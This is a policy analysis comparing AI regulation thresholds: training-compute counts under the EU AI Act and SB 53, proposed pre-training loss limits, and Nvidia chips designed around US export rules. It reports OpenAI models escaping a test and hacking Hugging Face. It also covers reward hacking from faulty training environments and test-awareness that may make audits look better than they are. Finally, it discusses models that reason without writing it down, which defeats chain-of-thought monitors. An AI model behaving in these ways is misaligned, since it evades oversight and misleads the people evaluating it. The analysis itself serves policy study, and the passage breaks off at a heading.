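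The European approach counts more compute, but it is harder to apply. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ operations generating a dataset and trains four models on it. If the developer adds the full amount to each model's total, it counts the same work four times. If it divides the amount among the models, the first model's total depends on how many others follow, which nobody knows when that model goes on sale.

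### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Whether to count training done after pre-training, the main training run, was once a minor question. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, according to Epoch AI. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage best and because regulators would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning.

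Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a compromise in which later training counts only if it uses more than 15 percent of the original compute. They derived the number from the scaling law. A 2 percent drop in loss is large enough to distinguish from chance, and it requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. They rounded the extra 14.4 percent up to 15 so that ordinary adjustments would not count.

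How training compute is counted can decide whether a law applies. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, SB 53 counts both, and the total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model. The model would stay below the threshold if only pre-training counted. It would also stay below under the 15 percent rule, because the later training is 13 percent of the original.

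SB 53's approach suits current training methods better than a pre-training count, which would miss a growing share of training compute. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and Epoch AI notes that such methods can use a lot of compute and produce large gains.

Even a complete count of training compute may not reflect gains in a model's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's performance on various tasks using between 0.1 and 1 percent of its pre-training compute. Adding that compute to the total barely moves the model towards a threshold.

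### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also get better answers from a model without further training by having it write out more reasoning, or try many answers and choose one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In mathematics and coding, they think this method can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but only if each answer uses 100,000 to 1 million times more compute.

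Compute used to generate answers after release doesn't count towards the thresholds. The AI Act's recital covers work intended to improve a model before deployment, and SB 53 covers training and modification. Leaving this compute out is reasonable because the amount depends on what users do after release, which the developer cannot know in advance. The expense also discourages developers from using more of it to improve answers in a product with millions of users, because they pay again for every answer. Somebody who needs only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one company's software, could bear the cost more easily.

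In the EU, the compute used to generate a model's answers counts if the developer saves those answers and trains another model on them, because they are then synthetic data. SB 53 has no such rule.

### Different totals for the same run

Two careful, honest engineers can reach different totals for the same model's training compute. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed principles to settle the main disagreements, and most of the exclusions it proposes lower the count.

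Developers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again when needed. The forum would leave out these repeated calculations because they don't make the model more capable. That is a fair argument, but repeating a full pass adds about 2*ND* operations, raising the total from 6*ND* to 8*ND*. A model with 500 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations without the repeated calculations and 1.04 × 10²⁶ with them. SB 53 refers only to the computing power used in training, so a strict reader could include them.

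The forum would also exclude versions of a model that the developer discards, since nothing from them goes directly into the final one. This seems right if the aim is to estimate capability, but the total is then a poor measure of how much the developer invested. The reasoning also fails if a discarded version generated training data for its successor.

It would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. That would let a developer report a run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations as 9.9 × 10²⁵. SB 53 contains no such margin.

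Some of the forum's principles make avoidance harder. The forum counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. If a developer trains several models separately, combines them and trains the result further, the compute used for all of them counts. But models that work together without any joint training are counted separately. A product that sends each question to one of five models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, relies on 2.5 × 10²⁶ training operations in total, yet none of its models exceeds the American threshold.

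| Item | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | All, regardless of precision |
| Fine-tuning | Counts if done before deployment | Counts | Only the best variant needs reporting in a fixed period, such as six months |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Repeated calculations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
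| Discarded versions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training the teacher | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Read literally, the AI Act's threshold in the first row would not count integer arithmetic, which the American wording includes. If a developer relied on this difference, the Commission could still designate the model.

### Runs divided between sites

Splitting a training run between data centers or cloud companies does not reduce the total, because the count under both SB 53 and the AI Act does not depend on where the operations take place. Reporting only one part of a split run would be evasion.

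Splitting the work among cloud companies makes evasion harder to detect, because each company sees only its own share and may not know that another is handling the rest. Each also has little reason to ask. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. SB 1047, the California bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered compute providers as well.

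To add up the parts of a training run split across several providers, a regulator would need to know who each provider's largest customers are and how much computing each one buys. The regulator would then hold commercially sensitive records about many customers who are doing nothing wrong, and still couldn't tell from those records whether a customer's computing went to one model or several.

Monitoring also becomes less useful as the necessary training runs get smaller. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried about proposals for international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough, even if nobody divides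 a run.

### Drift in both directions

As training methods improve, the compute needed to train a dangerous model can quickly fall below a threshold. For example, a certain ability might take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations when a legislature sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If the compute needed fell to a third every year, the ability would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations one year later. After three years it would take 8.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold too.

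Heim and Koessler found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, fast enough for a developer to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models, many of which may by then be harmless, while missing some of the most capable ones.

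If developers were cutting training runs short to escape duties, many models would fall just below the threshold and few just above it, whereas drift would spread models across the whole range below it. Outsiders cannot easily look for either pattern because the leading laboratories usually keep their compute secret.

### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, which cites a clarification on Twitter.

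McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI took on more of the algorithm research. Anthropic had created a different expectation earlier, when it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Later models may well have been bigger and still stayed below 10²⁶.

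Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53 despite the statement, because "most" leaves room for exceptions and a single model above the threshold is enough to make its maker a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he thought Opus 5.5 probably had too.

However, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so California's law did not require one for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic was publishing such information before any state required it, but another developer might not. An equally efficient rival that never trained a larger model would have no duties under the act, even if its models were among the best in the world.

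This looks like drift rather than an attempt to stay under the threshold. McCandlish said that 10²⁶ had been a starting point when Anthropic supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed its training was more efficient. A company sizing its models to stay under 10²⁶ would be unlikely to recommend a lower threshold. Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for efficiency, and outsiders cannot check its figures, but McCandlish acknowledged that revealing them also hurt the company competitively.

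In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, confirms that SB 53 did not cover the incident. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone. A lower threshold would not necessarily have been enough, since the event would also have had to meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

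### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are not meant to measure danger. Heim and Koessler treat compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly regards compute as a useful proxy until better measures are ready, and as one of several possible triggers for testing capabilities directly. A filter can be crude as long as it takes little effort to apply, works early and misses few of the models that matter.

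The argument works better for the EU AI Act than for SB 53. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, and it can change the threshold or add other indicators as technology develops. In California, a model that falls below the threshold gets no further review unless the Legislature changes the number. McCandlish's statement came four weeks before the Department of Technology's first annual review was due.

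Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would again cover many of the models that more efficient training has moved below the line, but it would also cover more harmless ones. It would still miss distilled models like the student in the example above, which used only 6 × 10²⁴ operations in its own training. And if methods keep improving, models with the same capabilities will fall below the new threshold too.

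McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his colleague Jared Kaplan discusses limits based on how well a model predicts text. California may move away from compute for some purposes. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the Legislature took "all" literally, a developer could not avoid those standards by training a smaller model.

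## Proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Unlike training compute, which is an input, this is closer to a measure of the result, so the limits would still cover a strong model that took little compute to train.

### Loss and perplexity

To score a model, its developer takes text outside the model's training data and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so loss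 is also called "log-perplexity".

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in the next:

- Loss = (0.693 + 1.386) / 2 = 1.04
- Perplexity = e^1.04 = 2.83, as if the model were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens

Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit on loss is a floor that models must not go below.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki made the proposal two days after the announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof and a few weeks after METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) describes both as reasons for growing alarm among AI researchers.

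Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, a laboratory can watch for them by tracking loss, even without knowing what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

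Pachocki therefore wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The developers would also agree on how to test such models and check each other's safety claims. However, Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

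The agreement needs to define the milestone as carefully as the limit. Unless it specifies what the new monitor must be able to detect, a laboratory that wants to continue could present almost any new tool as the successor.

OpenAI may not have long to settle these details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model from November scored 0.732. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, and at the slower rate in almost a year and a half. The faster rate comes from only a few months of models, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test text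 is small.

### Altman, Brockman and the White House accord

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argued that the rules must be shared, so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

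The proposal has a measure and a duty, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Altman also connected the idea to the White House accord on "super intelligence". He wrote that laboratories had already agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House released the accord and an executive order on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution"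 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, and adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

As reported, these commitments concern how companies supervise their work, and none requires a company to stop at a particular level of capability. The signatories could include a loss limit in their standards, but signing the accord did not commit them to one.

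### Which model the limit would have stopped

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it does not reflect progress made outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

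Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The table's losses and Anthropic capability scores are as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Anthropic's scores come from its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last column shows the public version, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

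| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on capability. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, a false trigger, and missed o3, the more capable model. o3 ranks above GPT-4.5 regardless of Anthropic's scoring, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for them (144 to 149 and 131 to 139) do not overlap. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

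These examples come from a period when pre-training was improving slowly. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pre-training, and that pre-training then began to improve again. At Anthropic, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. A loss limit would have tracked capability better in 2026 than in 2024. But a limit that stopped pre-training from improving would recreate the earlier conditions, because later training would again be the main way to improve models.

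In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit by comparing reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading laboratories, a gain that now takes a year would take about two under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the same rate would apply to them, since laboratories that could improve only through later training would put more effort into it.

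### Changing the number without weakening the model

Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would give developers a reason to raise the measured number, making their models look worse at prediction than they are. Kaplan's second objection is that this would be easy. A developer can make ordinary-looking technical choices that raise the measured loss without making the finished model, which is what customers pay for, any less capable. To lower a score for the finished model's abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the result, and auditors are more likely to catch misreporting.

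Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, even if it were otherwise extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

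Even a competent auditor would have trouble with borderline cases. A company might change its training objective because the new one works better, and raise the model's loss as a side effect. Here too, the auditor would need to know why the company made the change to distinguish ordinary planning from avoidance.

### Which stage of training is riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push laboratories toward smaller base models with much more intense reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan connects some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

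As evidence that stronger pre-training may be safer, he published automated audit results for four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. A lower score means less misbehavior.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misbehavior score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan called this preliminary, and four models from one company are limited evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the audit. Pachocki had predicted that such awareness would increase as loss fell, which would make the audits least informative for the models with the lowest loss, the ones that matter most here.

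The opposing argument is that better pre-training makes models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) supports this with a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot catch reasoning the model doesn't write down. Kaplan accepted that OpenAI had found the same relationship, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models. He replied that the models used as monitors also improve with pre-training, and thought that limiting pre-training alone was the greater risk.

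Both dangers seem real, and the published evidence does not show which is larger. Pachocki's limit at least addresses the danger relevant to its purpose, since it would lift when monitoring improved. But if it also led laboratories to rush into reinforcement learning, they would need better monitors even sooner.

### Different laboratories, different scales

Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a published loss of 0.313. OpenAI's unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. The old Claude is not the better model, despite its lower loss. Each laboratory measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Faisal (2026) repeats this caution from Kaplan in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

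One cause of such differences is how a laboratory divides text into tokens. Suppose two laboratories' models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If the first laboratory divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 400, their losses per token are 1.20 and 0.75. Under a rule requiring laboratories to stop when loss falls below 1.00 per token, only the second would have to stop. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit.

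Dividing the total by the number of characters removes this problem, giving 0.30 for both models. The laboratories would also need to use the same text, because some text, such as repetitive code, is easier to predict. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset. The choice of text would still matter, since a limit measured on code would stop a laboratory that specializes in code sooner than others.

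### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain in that research. He also wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having them.

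Adding a measure of finished models would largely answer the first objection, because it would have caught o3. It would also weaken the third, since a laboratory could no longer escape the limits by moving its effort into reinforcement learning. However, the agreement would have to specify whether a model must cross one limit or both. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145 on Anthropic's scale, requiring either would stop both GPT-4.5 and o3, while requiring both would stop neither. Requiring only one produces more false triggers, but requiring both lets a laboratory continue as long as it stays within one limit.

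A laboratory can also measure loss earlier, before reinforcement learning begins, which is one reason Pachocki favors it. It can test the finished model's capabilities only after training is complete.

Outside measurement would deal with the differences between laboratories and make manipulation much harder, provided evaluators could inspect the training process as well as the final score. It would do little about the pressure toward reinforcement learning, because even an honest laboratory would face it.

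Neither remedy stops laboratories from discovering better training methods while a limit is in force. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also takes this problem from Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal the unused methods, or that a company could use them all at once when the limit loosened or the company decided to break the agreement. They would prefer to restrict research on pre-training methods as well. They still support the simple loss limit because it would gain time and the laboratories could amend it later, but only if a reasonable third party decides whether a laboratory has crossed it, and Pachocki's proposal does not name a third party.

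## Export controls on AI chips: products designed to fit under the rule

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has been designing products around American export limits since 2022, whereas no laboratory has yet had to design a model around a limit on loss. The export limits and the chips' specifications are both public, which makes the chip controls the best-documented case of avoidance in AI policy, although Nvidia regards the products as ordinary compliance.

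Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally presumed that it would refuse a licence to ship China a chip that exceeded the limits.

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

The rule of October 7, 2022, applied only to chips that were fast enough at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

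Nvidia's A100 was slightly over the arithmetic limit and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400. The H800 followed in early 2023. It matched the arithmetic speed of the newer H100, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia had cut its link speed from 900 to 400. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, lowering the link speed was enough to avoid it. Nvidia said that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control", and that buyers could not program it to exceed that test.

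Good software can make up for much of the handicap of a slow link between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers made the chips calculate while transferring data, limited how many servers each token's data could travel to, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, the main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's compute threshold.

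V3 was competitive with leading American models of its time, so a chip designed to fit the 2022 rule allowed the kind of training that the rule was meant to hinder. The controls still had some effect, since DeepSeek gave up about 15 percent of each chip's processing units and a lot of engineering time to cope with the slow link. The often-quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 covers the final training, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, but not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

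### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

The bureau announced a stricter rule on October 17, 2023. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. The new rule dropped link speed from the test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their arithmetic speed alone. It also replaced the old measure of arithmetic with a more clearly defined one and added a second measure:

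- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation
- Performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest result. Speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data do not count. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, which for these chips is all of it.

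According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, can perform 296 trillion. Both chips use a piece of silicon with an area of about 814 square millimetres.

- H100: TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and density = 15,832 / 814 = 19.4
- H20: TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

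For chips intended for data centers, the rule had two levels:

| What the exporter needed | First way to meet the test | Second way to meet the test |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the bureau | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

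The H20 needed neither. Its TPP was 1.3 percent below 2,400, and its density was below 3.2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the density limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds". Without it, a company could have sold smaller chips that were each under the TPP limit but together matched a restricted chip. For example, a 200-square-millimetre chip with the H100's density would have a TPP of about 3,890, below the limit of 4,800, and four of them would almost equal an H100. Under the density test, each of the four needs a licence.

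Nvidia responded with the H20, a large chip with little computing power for its size. A chip with a TPP of almost 2,400 needs an area of more than 750 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2 (2,400 / 3.2). A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would have to stay below a density of 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres, but factories can print only about 860 square millimetres in one piece. The H20 was therefore close to the fastest chip that Nvidia could make from a single piece of silicon without having to notify the bureau.

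| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

Since link speed no longer counted under the rule, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second, which it had reduced on the H800. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, had never counted, and the H20 had more of it than the H100.

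### Why the H20 was good at running models

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights in use from its memory. For a single user, reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, so that the chip reads 70 gigabytes and does about 140 billion operations per token:

| | H100 | H20 |
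|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Highest possible speed for one user | About 48 tokens a second | About 57 tokens a second |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but is faster at this task.

The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for everybody. In this example, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 users for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. Above about 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times faster. It has a similar advantage in training, where a chip processes many tokens together. Long conversations favor the H20 again, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation from memory.

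The H20 was therefore poorly suited to training but good for some kinds of use. It became more valuable as developers began building models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

### Compliance or circumvention

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to fit under a particular limit and it still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In her view, the rule was meant to deny China a capability, and a chip that restored the capability defeated that purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the company was working closely with the government to make products that complied with its limits.

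Nvidia has a good argument that selling chips designed to fit under the 2022 rule was legitimate. The bureau said it had aimed the rule at key, cutting-edge technologies and had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". A government that publishes a performance limit presumably expects companies to sell products below it. Nvidia's sales were also not evasion, because it announced the chips openly and did not misstate what they could do.

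The objection is much stronger for the H800 than for the H20. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek showed that the chip's slower link was manageable. The H20 has 85 percent less arithmetic speed than the H100, which makes it much less useful for training. Whether the H20 defeated the rule's purpose depends on how broadly one reads it. In the 2023 rule, the bureau said it was concerned about the "development and deployment" of advanced models, but it limited arithmetic speed, which matters more for development than for deployment.

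### April 2025: a licence requirement and its reversal

The Trump administration told Nvidia on April 9, 2025, that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

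Officials had thus added the missing measurement about a year after the H20 went on sale. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, argued that selling China a chip well behind the best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

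The H20's capabilities were the same in July as in April. The government had changed its policy, so the reversal was not a case of Nvidia avoiding the rule, although Nvidia had lobbied for the change.

### The H200 and case-by-case review

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. The H200 far exceeds the 2023 limits and was not designed to fit under them. Exporters still need a licence for it, but on January 15, 2026, the bureau began reviewing applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

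To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that this time officials fitted the limit to an existing product. Officials also finally included memory bandwidth in a published test.

Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and have a third party in the United States test the chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), they must also confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese importer has to vet its own customers for the same reason. Under a separate arrangement, the chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

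Case-by-case review is harder to design around than a numerical threshold, but it depends on the reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Few sales followed approval at first. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China had its own import licences, and the first deliveries under them reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

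Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, then said on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them. China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), which cites a Georgetown researcher's view that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, had argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". If China is refusing the chips anyway, low sales are weak evidence of how well the American rule works.

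### Renting chips in other countries

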